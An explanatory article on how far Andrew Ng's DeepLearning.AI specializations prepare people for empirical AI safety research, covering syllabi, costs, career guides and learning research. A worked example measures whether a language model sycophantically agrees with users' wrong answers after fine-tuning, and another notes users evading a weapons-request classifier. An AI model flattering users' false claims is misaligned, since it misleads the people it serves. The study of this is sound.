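# DeepLearning.AI and Coursera machine learning courses as a first step into AI safety research

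## The courses and the research they are meant to lead to

The Machine Learning Specialization and the Deep Learning Specialization are two series of online courses in which Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, teaches people to build systems that learn from data. Ng's company DeepLearning.AI produces both, the first with Stanford Online, and Coursera, the course platform Ng co-founded, hosts them. "Specialization" is Coursera's name for a series of courses that a learner takes in order, with a certificate at the end. The Machine Learning Specialization had 858,172 people enrolled in November 2026. The Deep Learning Specialization had 984,949 in May 2026 and 1,006,550 by November.

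Some of these learners hope to work in AI safety, the field that looks for technical ways to keep AI systems from doing harm. Both series teach the machine learning that safety researchers use every day, but neither is about safety itself. A newcomer has to judge how much of this machine learning a course teaches, and whether the same months would be better spent on a project-heavy alternative, where learners spend most of their time building or reproducing something.

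### From one Stanford course to two specializations

Ng's first online machine learning course dates from 2011 or 2012. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, said in August 2017 that the new Deep Learning Specialization came six years to the day after the first course, which gives 2011. DeepLearning.AI gives 2012, the year Coursera was founded. The earlier date may refer to the original Stanford course and the later one to its release on Coursera. Learners needed some mathematics before they began, and wrote their exercises in Octave, a free language for numerical work. DeepLearning.AI says 4.8 million people have taken the course.

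Ng launched the Deep Learning Specialization in 2017, after leaving the Chinese search company Baidu, where he had run the AI laboratory. He released it under the name deeplearning.ai instead of Stanford's, with the chip maker Nvidia as industry partner. DeepLearning.AI last revised it substantially in April 2021.

The older course became the three-part Machine Learning Specialization in 2022. Python replaced Octave, the syllabus added decision trees and neural network software, and the mathematics became less prominent. On its page for the *Machine Learning Specialization*, DeepLearning.AI recommends the new version to people who gave up on the original because of the mathematics. The changes made the course accessible to more people but did not bring it closer to research.

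### The Machine Learning Specialization

A learner needs to know loops, functions and if/else statements, plus school arithmetic and algebra. Each lesson starts with a picture of the idea and an informal explanation, then moves to code. The videos on the underlying mathematics are optional throughout the series.

The first course, *Supervised Machine Learning*, covers linear regression, which predicts a number, and logistic regression, which predicts yes or no. Learners build both with NumPy and scikit-learn, two standard Python packages. In the second, *Advanced Learning Algorithms*, they train a neural network to sort inputs into several classes, then build decision trees and combine many of them to make one prediction. Ng also gives advice on getting a model to work on new data. The third course covers clustering, anomaly detection and recommender systems, and ends with a small reinforcement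 learning model, which learns by trial and reward.

Learners do nearly all the practical work in notebooks, which are browser documents that mix text with code they can run and edit cell by cell. Ungraded notebooks with sample code and interactive graphs come first, followed by graded ones. An autograder, a program that runs the learner's code against prepared tests, marks the graded notebooks. DeepLearning.AI lists the *Machine Learning Specialization* on its own platform as having 151 videos, 32 code examples and 42 graded assignments.

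Estimates of how long the three courses take range from 50 to 94 hours. DeepLearning.AI puts the total at 94 hours, but the FAQ on the same page suggests three weeks for the first course, four for the second and three for the third, at five hours a week, which comes to only 50. Coursera estimates two months at 10 hours a week, or 80 to 90 hours, and TechRepublic's *Coursera releases updated Machine Learning Specialization course* gives two months at about eight hours a week. The larger totals seem more believable, because Coursera allots 34 hours to the second course alone, while the weekly schedule allows 20. For someone planning around a job, 94 hours is the safer figure.

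### The Deep Learning Specialization

The second series, the *Deep Learning Specialization*, is harder to enter. DeepLearning.AI expects intermediate Python, including data structures such as lists and dictionaries, and recommends basic linear algebra and some familiarity with machine learning. For this series, the estimates of length agree well: its page lists 127 hours and 29 minutes, the suggested schedule of 24 weeks at five hours a week comes to 120 hours, and Coursera's three months at 10 hours a week comes to about 130.

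Coursera lists hours for four of the five courses. The second course's figure in the table below is approximate because it is DeepLearning.AI's total minus the hours for the other four. The notebook counts come from DeepLearning.AI's *[2021 Update] Deep Learning Specialization Change Log* (2021).

| Course | Weeks | Hours | Graded notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neural Networks and Deep Learning | 4 | 25 | 5 |
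| 2. Improving Deep Neural Networks | 3 | about 22 | 5 |
| 3. Structuring Machine Learning Projects | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 4. Convolutional Neural Networks | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| 5. Sequence Models | 4 | 37 | 8 |

That makes 26 graded notebooks over 17 weeks. Adding one quiz a week gives 43, the number of graded assignments that DeepLearning.AI advertises. A "week" is only a unit of material. The blog post *Some Notes on Coursera’s Andrew Ng Deep Learning Speciality* (2018) describes it as a little under two hours of video plus the assignments, done at the learner's own pace.

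Course 1 starts with logistic regression, treated as a neural network with a single unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training compares that number with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Learners then add a hidden layer and, in the fourth week, write a deeper network step by step in NumPy and apply it to a task. They see more of how a network works here than elsewhere in the series.

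Course 2 is about making training work. Its notebooks cover setting the starting weights, stopping a network from memorising its examples, checking numerically that the gradients (the directions in which to shift the weights) are correct, and comparing optimisation methods. In the last week, learners are first introduced to the software library that will do most of this for them from then on.

In the two weeks of Course 3, Ng discusses how to run a machine learning project, including how to analyse a system's errors and when to reuse a network trained for another task. The course contains no programming.

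Course 4 is a 36-hour course on convolutional networks, the classic design for images. These networks slide small filters across a picture, so they can recognise an edge or an eye anywhere in it. Learners build this operation by hand, then work through deep image classifiers, car detection, pixel-by-pixel labelling of a street scene, face recognition, and style transfer from one picture to another.

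Course 5 covers sequences such as text and sound, mostly through recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a running summary forward to the next step. The exercises include generating dinosaur names letter by letter, improvising jazz, detecting a spoken trigger word, and translating with an attention mechanism, which lets the network weigh some parts of its input more than others.

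The final week, which DeepLearning.AI added in the 2021 revision, covers transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer's central operation is self-attention. For every word in a text, the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Because every word can draw on every other directly, the model doesn't need a running summary. Learners build the basic architecture in one graded notebook. In two of the ungraded labs, they adapt transformers that others have already trained to pick out names in a text or to answer questions.

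Coursera's page for *Sequence Models* lists 5 of the course's 37 videos and 1 of its 8 programming assignments under the transformer week. It gives 37 hours for the whole course but doesn't break them down by week. Transformers would get about 5 hours if the time is proportional to the number of videos, or about 9 if the four weeks are equally long. That would leave 28 to 32 hours for recurrent networks and the older language techniques around them, while image networks get 36 hours. This split is lopsided for someone who wants to study language models, and it reflects the field of 2017 more than the present one. Courses 1 and 2 have aged much better, because what they teach about training applies to any neural network, including transformers.

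The software has aged too. Both specializations use TensorFlow, one of the two dominant libraries for building neural networks, but most AI safety exercises use the other, PyTorch. The Deep Learning Specialization moved from TensorFlow 1.13 to 2.3 in its 2021 revision, and Coursera still listed TensorFlow among its tools in November 2026. In *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum, a learner called ManiR described trying to run an image notebook at home under version 2.16 and finding that it relied on a command that had since been deprecated. ManiR was told that DeepLearning.AI had no plans to update the course to the latest libraries in the near future. ManiR then repaired the supporting files with help from Cursor, an AI coding tool, and considered the repair a learning exercise.

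Nobody on the forum seems to expect the courses to move to PyTorch. In a November 2025 thread, *TensorFlow vs. PyTorch*, a respondent doubted it would happen because the notebooks had last changed in 2021. DeepLearning.AI has instead put PyTorch into a separate professional certificate by Laurence Moroney, released in October 2025. A graduate of the two specializations who goes on to safety exercises should expect to learn a second library. The concepts carry over, but the commands and debugging habits take some time to learn.

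### What is free and what is not

When the Deep Learning Specialization opened in 2017, anyone could take the courses for free, but Coursera charged $49 a month for graded assignments and certificates. *Some Notes on Coursera's Andrew Ng Deep Learning Speciality* points out that Ng's original machine learning course had included grading in its free version.

Coursera's price was still $49 a month in early 2026, but the company offered less for free. In *Introducing Coursera’s new course preview experience*, Hannan, the company's marketing chief, announced that a preview would replace free auditing. The preview gives visitors the first module of nearly every course, including graded work, after which they have to pay or apply for financial aid. Dhawal Shah of Class Central wrote in July 2025 that massive open online courses "as originally conceived, are now truly dead", and Robes reported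 his verdict to German readers on an education blog.

On DeepLearning.AI's own platform, all the course videos are free, but the practice requires a paid membership called Pro. *Introducing DeepLearning.AI Pro*, Ng's October 2025 letter launching the membership, describes what it adds as "critical hands-on learning": labs, practice questions and certificates. Free members can also use the forum, but they cannot take the quizzes or open the interactive labs, according to the company's help page, *What do I get with the DeepLearning.AI Pro membership*. Pro costs $30 a month, or $25 a month if paid yearly. It covers both specializations and, according to the company's page *DeepLearning.AI Membership*, more than 150 courses in all, including the short courses on language models.

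At Coursera's suggested pace, the first series takes two months and the second takes three. On Coursera they cost $98 and $147, or $245 together, compared with $150 for five months of Pro. Both companies charge by the month, so slower learners pay more. Watching everything on DeepLearning.AI's platform is free, but learners who do only that miss the graded coding, which is the part that matters for anyone heading towards research.

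The American Council on Education recommends the Deep Learning Specialization for 10 college credits, though each institution can refuse to grant them. DeepLearning.AI states that the Machine Learning Specialization earns no university credit.

### What an empirical safety researcher does

Technical safety research ranges from theory to experiment. Theorists reason about systems that may exist in future, often by proving theorems. Empirical researchers work on current models. They look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, try to remove it, and test whether they succeeded. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes empirical work as involving a great deal of programming and machine learning engineering. Ng's courses are plausible preparation for empirical work rather than theory.

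Suppose a language model tends to give in when users are wrong. It answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but agrees when the user says it is surely Sydney. A team has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a modest set of chosen examples, here conversations in which the assistant politely corrects the user. The team now wants to know whether the model still gives in.

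A researcher first needs a way to count how often the model gives in to a user's wrong answer. She collects 200 factual questions that the model answers correctly, both before and after fine-tuning, when the user expresses no opinion. Then she writes a second version of each question in which the user first asserts a wrong answer. Using only questions the model already answers correctly keeps her from counting gaps in its knowledge as giving in.

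She spends Tuesday writing code. The script loads both versions of the model, asks each one every question, and saves the full answers along with the settings that produced them. A second language model sorts the answers into "held firm" and "gave in". Because the sorting model makes mistakes, she reads a hundred of the answers herself and finds that it has been counting polite hedges as "gave in". She rewrites its instructions and runs everything again.

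By Wednesday, the tests show that the original model gave in on 60% of the questions and the fine-tuned model on 8%. Stopping here would be a mistake, because the test questions closely resemble the conversations in the fine-tuning data. The model may have learned to resist only one style of wrong assertion.

On Thursday she writes 200 new cases in which the mistake appears in another form, such as inside an email the user wants summarised or in a code comment. The fine-tuned model gives in on 41% of them. With 200 cases the margin of error is about 7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 200)), so chance does not explain the difference from 8%. She still needs two comparisons to interpret the result. She has to run the original model on the new test, because a fall from 80% to 41% would be a much larger improvement than a fall from 45%. She also has to test a copy of the model fine-tuned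 on the same amount of unrelated conversation, to see whether any extra training has this effect.

The original model scored 58% on the new cases and the control copy scored 57%, so the fine-tuning helped somewhat, but much of the behaviour remained outside the setting where the team had trained against it. At Friday's meeting, the team must decide whether to gather more varied training data, look inside the model for what causes the behaviour, or drop the method.

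That choice and most of the week's work belong to different roles. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. Leads program less and need more theoretical understanding and "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth the effort. In empirical work, the contributor is often a research engineer, who builds and runs machine learning experiments, usually within an agenda set by other people. 80,000 Hours says the boundary is blurring at some large laboratories, and even in the invented week the engineer made some decisions herself, including coming up with Thursday's test.

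Ng's two specializations cover a few separate parts of this work. Anyone who has finished them will know what fine-tuning does to a network's weights and why a test set must differ from the training data. Course 3 of the deep learning series, on errors and project strategy, is closest to the doubts the researcher had on Wednesday, but it is the only course without code. The labs where learners fine-tune transformers are ungraded. Neither syllabus lists scoring a language model's free-text answers, which took up most of the researcher's Tuesday.

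For practice beyond the basics, 80,000 Hours' suggestions include replicating papers, which means rebuilding a published method and checking whether it gives the same main results. Much of the work is the same as in the week above, but the original researchers have already chosen the question, and the learner can check their own results against the published numbers.

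## Where safety career guides place the courses

People who give career advice on AI safety have been publishing suggestions since at least 2022 for where newcomers can learn the basics before replicating a paper. Most of them mention Ng's courses, but none puts those courses first.

The most detailed early guide is *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) by Charlie Rogers-Smith. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people want. Rogers-Smith had feedback from 13 people, several of them well-known safety researchers. In the same year, a Stanford student published a guide for future research engineers that splits the path into seven levels. The organisers of ML Safety Scholars, a funded course that ran in the summer of 2022, wrote study suggestions titled *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*.

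Two more documents are for people who have just finished an introductory course on AI safety. The first is undated, but one of its links has a 2022 tag. It opens with an excerpt from Adam Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* and ends with an unsigned list of next steps, so the course recommendations may not be Gleave's. An organiser at the University of Michigan wrote the second for people in his programme. He mentions Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which suggests he wrote it in 2023 or later.

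80,000 Hours has published two sets of recommendations. One is its career review of technical safety research, which is undated but was still online in August 2026. The other is *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a June 2025 list of 67 resources that the organisation's career advisers helped choose.

The guides most often list Ng's course alongside fast.ai, which is free, teaches deep learning through code and skips most of the mathematics.

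| Guide | Date | Ng's courses | Other courses it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers-Smith | 2022 | Deep Learning Specialization, as one of two options | fast.ai for practice; a New York University (NYU) course as the other option |
| Seven-level guide by a Stanford student | 2022 | Deep Learning Specialization second of seven; original machine learning course second of six; first course of the new Machine Learning Specialization sixth of six | fast.ai first for deep learning; an MIT course first for machine learning |
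| *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* | 2022 | Machine learning course, as an optional head start | The same MIT course, as the start of the programme |
| Next-steps document with the Gleave excerpt | Undated, probably 2022 | None | fast.ai as "default option"; Google, Stanford, NYU and others |
| Michigan organiser's next steps | Undated, probably 2023 | Deep learning course, "another good option" | A Michigan course on computer vision |
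| 80,000 Hours, career review | Undated, online in August 2026 | "The various courses at deeplearning.ai" | fast.ai and Full Stack Deep Learning beside them; MIT and NYU for more detail |
| 80,000 Hours, resource list | June 2025, later revised | None | ARENA, BlueDot Impact, Andrej Karpathy, Jacob Hilton, Google |

Five of the seven documents recommend at least one of Ng's courses, which suggests that safety advisers don't think poorly of them. The only low placing is sixth of six, in the Stanford student's guide, and even that is hard to interpret.

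### What second place means

Rogers-Smith numbers his three deep learning courses, with fast.ai first and Ng's specialization second, but the numbers aren't a ranking. He recommends getting practical experience from something like fast.ai and also taking either Ng's specialization or the NYU course by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. He describes Ng's as the standard deep learning class and equates it with CS 230, Stanford's own course on the subject. Fast.ai and Ng's specialization serve different purposes in this plan, so many readers would end up taking both.

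The Stanford student lists the resources in each category roughly from best to worst, and readers are supposed to choose one of the seven general deep learning courses. Anyone who simply follows the order will take fast.ai, which is first, and skip Ng's Deep Learning Specialization, which is second. Second is still a high ranking, above the NYU course, the official PyTorch tutorials, the Michigan course that the organiser there admired so much, a Udacity course and a popular online textbook.

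The machine learning list includes two of Ng's courses. His original Stanford course, which has Octave exercises, is second of six, behind MIT's introduction to machine learning. *Supervised Machine Learning*, the first course of the Machine Learning Specialization that replaced it, is last. The student doesn't explain why the two are so far apart. The new version had only just come out, so the student may have added it to the end of a finished list without meaning to rank it.

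A bigger problem with relying on these placings is that the guides borrow from each other, so their agreement on fast.ai and Ng is much weaker evidence than seven separate opinions would be. The student was not yet a research engineer, had not tried everything on the lists, and described their own guide as mostly a distillation of other career guides and conversations with people in the field. Rogers-Smith says he copied material outright from several researchers, including Gleave. Gleave then reviewed the 80,000 Hours career review, which thanks Rogers-Smith for his help, and the next-steps document links to Rogers-Smith's guide. None of the guides compares how learners fared after taking one course or the other.

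The guides give more detail on when to take a course. The Stanford student puts machine learning at level three and deep learning at level four, after an introduction to safety and a level on software engineering. Level four also includes small projects and writing the core of a neural network library from scratch. The learner then builds a transformer at level five, reimplements the main contribution of at least five papers at level six, and runs original experiments at level seven. Rogers-Smith uses the same order in fewer steps. He warns that basic deep learning isn't enough to make someone a great research lead or contributor, and he calls paper replications essential for people who want contributor roles.

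80,000 Hours puts the courses at the same early stage without ranking them. Its review suggests starting with an online textbook or the neural network videos from 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel on YouTube. Introductory courses such as fast.ai and DeepLearning.AI's come next, followed by university courses for readers who want more detail. The review doesn't single out any of the more than 150 courses in DeepLearning.AI's catalogue, so it gives beginners little help in choosing one. It also warns that the amount of machine learning readers need varies a great deal between roles, and that they should find out how much they need before putting in hundreds of hours.

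### The lists without Ng

The next-steps document and the 2025 resource list both leave Ng out. 80,000 Hours says its list, which includes five courses, shows what its advisers most commonly recommend. Because Ng is so well known, his absence might suggest that advisers no longer send people to his courses.

But the five include a "Google ML Course", presumably Google's machine learning crash course, a beginners' introduction that the next-steps document also recommends. The Stanford student placed a Google introduction fourth of six, two places below Ng's original course. A policy against beginner courses therefore doesn't explain why Ng was left off the 2025 list.

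The other resources on the list are harder. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, wrote a deep learning curriculum that 80,000 Hours' career review calls "probably very challenging without mentorship". The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) trains people in safety research engineering and publishes its exercises. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy teaches people to build neural networks from scratch in his *Zero to Hero* series, and BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety itself.

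An earlier version of the list, 80,000 Hours' *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*, helps to explain this selection. It describes its intended readers as people who are keen on technical safety and have "a related skill set". Someone with a physics degree or a software job needs a first course less than a complete beginner does. The revised version no longer mentions the skill set and adds new fellowships and more advice from researchers, but it keeps the same five courses.

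Both lists link to guides that do recommend Ng. The next-steps document includes Rogers-Smith's guide among its readings. The 2025 list, which 80,000 Hours calls "noncomprehensive", links to the Stanford student's seven levels and to 80,000 Hours' own career review. These links suggest that the compilers weren't trying to steer readers away from the Deep Learning Specialization.

The Michigan organiser's recommendation shows that a course's omission from a guide can mean little. After linking to several guides, he wrote that he didn't think any of them included Ng's deep learning course, but he recommended it anyway. He seems to have seen the omission as an oversight. He may also have been wrong that the course was missing, since both big 2022 guides include it.

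The 2025 list is still some evidence that 80,000 Hours' advisers no longer send people to Ng's courses by default. In 2022 Rogers-Smith could treat Ng's specialization as the standard class, but three years later it wasn't on the advisers' short list of favourites. The most likely explanation is that better-targeted material had appeared. ARENA's exercises, for example, use PyTorch and get to transformers quickly, and Ng's series does neither. 80,000 Hours doesn't give a reason, so this is a guess.

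### Criticism with a reason attached

None of the seven documents contains serious criticism of either specialization. The closest any comes is a remark in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, which suggested Ng's machine learning course or a similar one from Udacity to students who wanted a head start. It described both as "more conceptual" and less mathematical than the MIT course that opened the programme.

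This criticism is mild, but the organisers acted on it. They told most students to take the MIT course even if they had studied machine learning before, "especially online", because it would probably cover the mathematics more thoroughly than they were used to. A student with Ng's certificate would normally have spent the first two weeks repeating much of the same material. The only alternative was an advanced track from a PhD-level course at Carnegie Mellon University, and the organisers warned that this track was extremely fast.

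The organisers wanted more mathematics. They did not object to online courses, since their own MIT material was online, and a program marked some of its questions and allowed unlimited retries. Given the date, they were probably describing Ng's original course, so their reason applies more strongly to its less mathematical successor. It has no bearing on the Deep Learning Specialization.

The guides differ on how much the missing mathematics matters. 80,000 Hours considers it generally much less important than programming and practical machine learning. Rogers-Smith agrees that a person can understand deep learning with very basic linear algebra and calculus, but expects a weak foundation to cause problems eventually. For a future research engineer, 80,000 Hours' view seems more accurate, at least at the start. Someone who hopes to move towards theory should probably follow the ML Safety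 Scholars organisers' advice and take the harder course.

Rogers-Smith is also unsure how useful what he calls "old school" language techniques are. He lists them separately from modern transformers among the topics to study after the basics, and suggests a Stanford course for them. He thinks they may be worth learning for people who want to do research on language processing. He doesn't direct this doubt at Ng, but by his reasoning, a learner taking the Deep Learning Specialization would lose less by skipping the weeks of *Sequence Models* that come before transformers than by skipping the first two courses.

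He thinks PyTorch is a good library to start with, but tells people who are already good with TensorFlow that they can probably wait to switch until a project or job requires it. This is somewhat reassuring for people who have finished Ng's series, but it is a weaker reason for a beginner to choose TensorFlow.

Fast.ai usually comes first in these rankings, but it also receives the bluntest criticism of any beginners' course. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, he calls fast.ai a good introduction but "a fair bit more effort than is necessary", and instead suggests a Karpathy video that explains neural networks. For PyTorch, he sets one small goal, getting a linear regression to run on a graphics processor in Google's free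 notebook service, and expects people to learn the rest as they need it.

In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda likewise advises learning the "minimum viable basics" and then doing research. The first stage should cover the essentials broadly, without much depth, and take a month at most. Learners then do research projects of one to five days each.

The Deep Learning Specialization doesn't fit well into that month. At 127 hours, it would take about 30 hours a week, and adding the Machine Learning Specialization would raise that to about 50. Nanda's complaint about effort would therefore apply to Ng's series too. But Nanda is writing about a field that he says people can learn on their own, with modest computing power and quick feedback on whether an idea works. Research that depends on large training runs or a big shared codebase may be harder to enter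 after four weeks.

### What training programmes ask for

Programmes that train people for safety work have a more practical reason to think about preparation, because they have to teach the people who join. None of the programmes described here asks for a DeepLearning.AI certificate, and the preparation they ask for takes much less time than a specialization.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course, taken over six days or six weeks. Participants should understand the basics of how developers train and fine-tune language models. They should also know that AI progress depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that networks learn through gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights that Ng teaches at length. BlueDot Impact says its two-hour *AI Foundations* course is enough preparation for anyone who doesn't know this. A reading group at MIT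 expects similar knowledge, which it describes in *Week 0*, its page of optional preparation. Participants should be able to explain roughly how neural networks learn and what a transformer consists of, and the organisers consider a set of 3Blue1Brown videos sufficient.

These requirements are low because the programmes are mostly reading and discussion. The MIT organisers say they aim for conceptual understanding rather than hands-on skill. The requirements are therefore not evidence that two hours of background is enough for research engineering.

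The bootcamps, where people write code all day, are a better test. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, a two-week programme in summer 2025 that drew on ARENA's exercises, was for people new to mechanistic interpretability. Participants were expected to know basic linear algebra and Python, and to have some familiarity with AI safety, such as from an introductory course.

ARENA asks for more programming. For its ninth round, in London in October and November 2026, it wanted people who could code well in Python and knew some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants also had to take a coding assessment. A few weeks before the start, the organisers send the 30 or so participants about eight hours of reading and exercises on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a library for rearranging arrays of numbers. Someone who had learned only TensorFlow would have to start using PyTorch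 at this point, despite Rogers-Smith's advice about waiting.

The call for applicants doesn't name any machine learning course to take beforehand. ARENA begins with an optional week on the fundamentals, as the eighth round did that May. The topics include how networks learn, how to choose an optimisation method and how convolutional networks work. Ng covers much of the same material in the first, second and fourth courses of the Deep Learning Specialization, which take about 83 hours in total. The two differ in depth, and ARENA participants learn alongside others with teaching assistants in the room rather than working through notebooks at home. In the week after the fundamentals, ARENA participants build their own version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

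Ng's courses could still help an applicant who knows Python but has never trained a network, because a week is a short time to learn all of this from scratch. But the courses don't replace the week, which ARENA recommends even to people who are familiar with the fundamentals. Participants may skip it if they can't attend and the organisers are confident that they know the material.

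## The case for taking a specialization first

The case for starting with a course applies mainly to people who study alone, as most people considering Ng's courses do. An ARENA participant who gets stuck can ask a teaching assistant, but someone studying alone has nobody to point out that their project is far too large, that a standard method already exists, or that a strange result comes from a bug rather than a misunderstanding of how training works.

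Ng makes this case in a holiday letter, *How to Gain New Skills and Sharpen Old Ones*. Some developers tell newcomers to plunge straight into building, which he calls "bad advice" because people who don't know the foundations risk reinventing what already exists, and probably doing it badly. He has interviewed job candidates who had invented their own way to split documents for a language model to search, although standard ways exist. Others had duplicated known methods for evaluating AI agents. Ng thinks a couple of courses would have saved them weeks.

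His evidence is a few anecdotes, and he sells courses. The candidates had also built enough to get an interview with him, so those weeks weren't entirely wasted. He makes an exception for people already surrounded by experienced AI developers, which would cover most of ARENA's participants but not someone studying at home in the evenings.

Ng doesn't claim that courses are enough. In the same letter, he points out that nobody has ever become a pilot just by taking courses. In a 2022 interview, *Andrew Ng on How His Updated Machine Learning Specialization Can Help You*, he tells people who finish the Machine Learning Specialization to start building a portfolio of projects while they continue taking courses, most commonly the Deep Learning Specialization. The projects can be small, such as predicting whether a favourite sports team will win or automating part of a colleague's work. He also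 suggests looking for data to analyse in one's current job, or taking on tasks in other people's projects that slightly stretch one's skills.

When Ng has no project in mind, he takes courses or reads papers, and he says he always ends up with many ideas. This partly answers the worry that a beginner can't choose a sensible project. Courses help a beginner learn what is possible to build, but they help much less with deciding which safety questions are worth asking.

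### Reading a failure

A beginner who knows the right concepts can learn from a model that doesn't work. The second course of the *Deep Learning Specialization* covers bias and variance, two ways a model can go wrong, and the third covers comparisons with human performance.

Suppose a network that sorts photographs gets 1% of its training set wrong, but 11% of its validation set, the photographs held back from training. People sorting the same photographs get about 1% wrong. Human error is a rough guide to the lowest error anyone could expect, because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to sort.

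Training error minus human error is 0 points, so the network has learned its training photographs about as well as it could. Validation error minus training error is 10 points, so much of what it learned doesn't carry over to new photographs. This is overfitting, or high variance, in which the network has learned peculiarities of its examples along with the general pattern. The usual remedies are more training data, a smaller network, or regularisation, which discourages memorising. One form penalises large weights. Another, dropout, switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

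Now suppose a second network has the same 11% validation error but gets 10% wrong in training. The gaps are now 9 points and 1 point. This network hasn't learned its own training photographs, so it needs more capacity, longer training or a better optimisation method, and dropout would probably make it worse. Someone who looks only at the 11% can't tell the two networks apart and might spend a week enlarging the first one, whose training error has almost no room to fall.

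The cause could also be a bug in the evaluation script, which might resize photographs incorrectly. The learner can check by running that script on the training photographs. If the error stays near 1%, overfitting is the better explanation. If it jumps to 11%, the script is probably at fault.

The third course also deals with training and test data that don't match, which is a common problem for safety classifiers. For example, a company might train a classifier to block requests for help with making weapons, using requests written by contractors. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of the training requests wrong, 2% of the contractors' requests held back for validation, and 14% of requests from real users. Ordinary overfitting would have shown up in the validation set, so more dropout is unlikely to help much. The 12-point gap is between contractors' requests and those from real users, who may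 write in slang, switch languages or present the request as part of a story. An engineer would sort a few hundred of the mistakes by type, then add training examples of the most common types.

Before collecting more data, she should measure human error again on the new requests. If reviewers disagree on 10% of them, the policy is probably unclear, and more examples labelled under the same policy won't fix that.

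The method has limits in safety work. People trying to get past a classifier look for the requests it handles worst, so a low average error is less reassuring than it would be in classifying photographs. For some tasks, such as finding a well-hidden flaw in a long program, people make too many mistakes for human error to be a useful baseline.

The argument for an ordered syllabus is that machine learning has dozens of ideas like this diagnosis, and a beginner doesn't know which ones to look up. This one alone doesn't justify 127 hours of lectures and notebooks, because anyone can learn it from a page of text.

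### What psychologists have found about beginners

Educational psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much help beginners need. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues that beginners learn poorly when they have to discover the essentials for themselves.

Their explanation starts from working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. It can hold about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and people can probably work on just two or three at a time. These limits don't apply to things a person already knows well. An expert recognises a familiar kind of problem and remembers what to do, while a beginner has to search for a solution, which uses up the attention needed for learning. People can work on problems this way for a long time and learn almost nothing. Someone writing a transformer as a first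 project has to think about Python, an unfamiliar library, the shapes of the arrays and the idea of attention all at once.

Psychologists have tested this most directly with worked examples, problems with the whole solution written out. In experiments from the 1980s that Kirschner and colleagues describe, algebra students who studied worked examples learned more than students who solved equivalent problems, a result known as the worked-example effect. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies of mathematics learners, from primary school to university. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the worked-example group would do better than about 68% of the comparison group. Correct examples alone had larger effects than examples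 containing mistakes, which is some evidence against the idea that beginners learn best from mistakes.

Kirschner and colleagues also object to teaching a science by having students act like scientists. Researchers draw on years of knowledge when they investigate open questions, and the way they work isn't necessarily a good way for a beginner to learn. If Kirschner and colleagues are right, the fact that safety researchers run experiments doesn't mean a newcomer should start by running them.

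Kirschner and colleagues cite a 1989 review of about 70 studies, some of which found that weaker students given little guidance scored lower after the teaching than before it. Earlier work by the same reviewer found that less able learners who chose the less guided version of a course tended to like it even though they learned less, so enjoyment is not a reliable guide to how much a student is learning.

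But the paper's critics objected to how broadly it used the term "minimal guidance". In *Problem-based learning is compatible with human cognitive architecture*, Schmidt, Loyens and colleagues (2007) agree that beginners need guidance. They argue that problem-based learning, in which students start from a problem and learn what they need to solve it, can provide that guidance because teachers can adjust how much help they give. Anyone who recommends ARENA's exercises or a paper replication with a mentor could make the same argument. The experiments are good evidence against giving a beginner a vague goal and no starting code, but much weaker evidence for choosing Ng's videos over a well-supported project. Research on "productive failure", in which learners try a problem before anyone teaches the method, further complicates that comparison.

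Most of this evidence also comes from outside machine learning. A computing educator wrote in the magazine Communications of the ACM that the research was strong evidence that computing teachers were doing something wrong, but conceded that it offered few obvious answers about how to teach better.

### When the help gets in the way

Worked examples help less as people learn, and can even become a hindrance. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. A person who already knows how to solve a problem still has to read the explanation and match it against what they know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing.

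*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviewed the experiments. Some followed the same trainees over several weeks, with intensive training between tests. Others compared separate groups of less and more knowledgeable learners. The table gives five of the review's comparisons, with effects in standard deviations and the number of learners in brackets. Positive numbers favour the first method and negative numbers favour the second.

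| What people learned | Methods compared | Novices | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs for relay circuits | Worked examples, or solving problems | 0.90 (24) | 0.23 (24) |
| Using a database program | Worked examples, or exploring | 0.91 (17) | −0.31 (15) |
| Coordinate geometry | Worked examples, or solving problems | 1.20 (21) | −0.36 (21) |
| Analysing electrical circuits | Example then problem, or problem then example | 0.33 (62) | −0.37 (60) |
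| Technology skills and a subject | One after the other, or both together | 1.47 (8) | −0.30 (12) |

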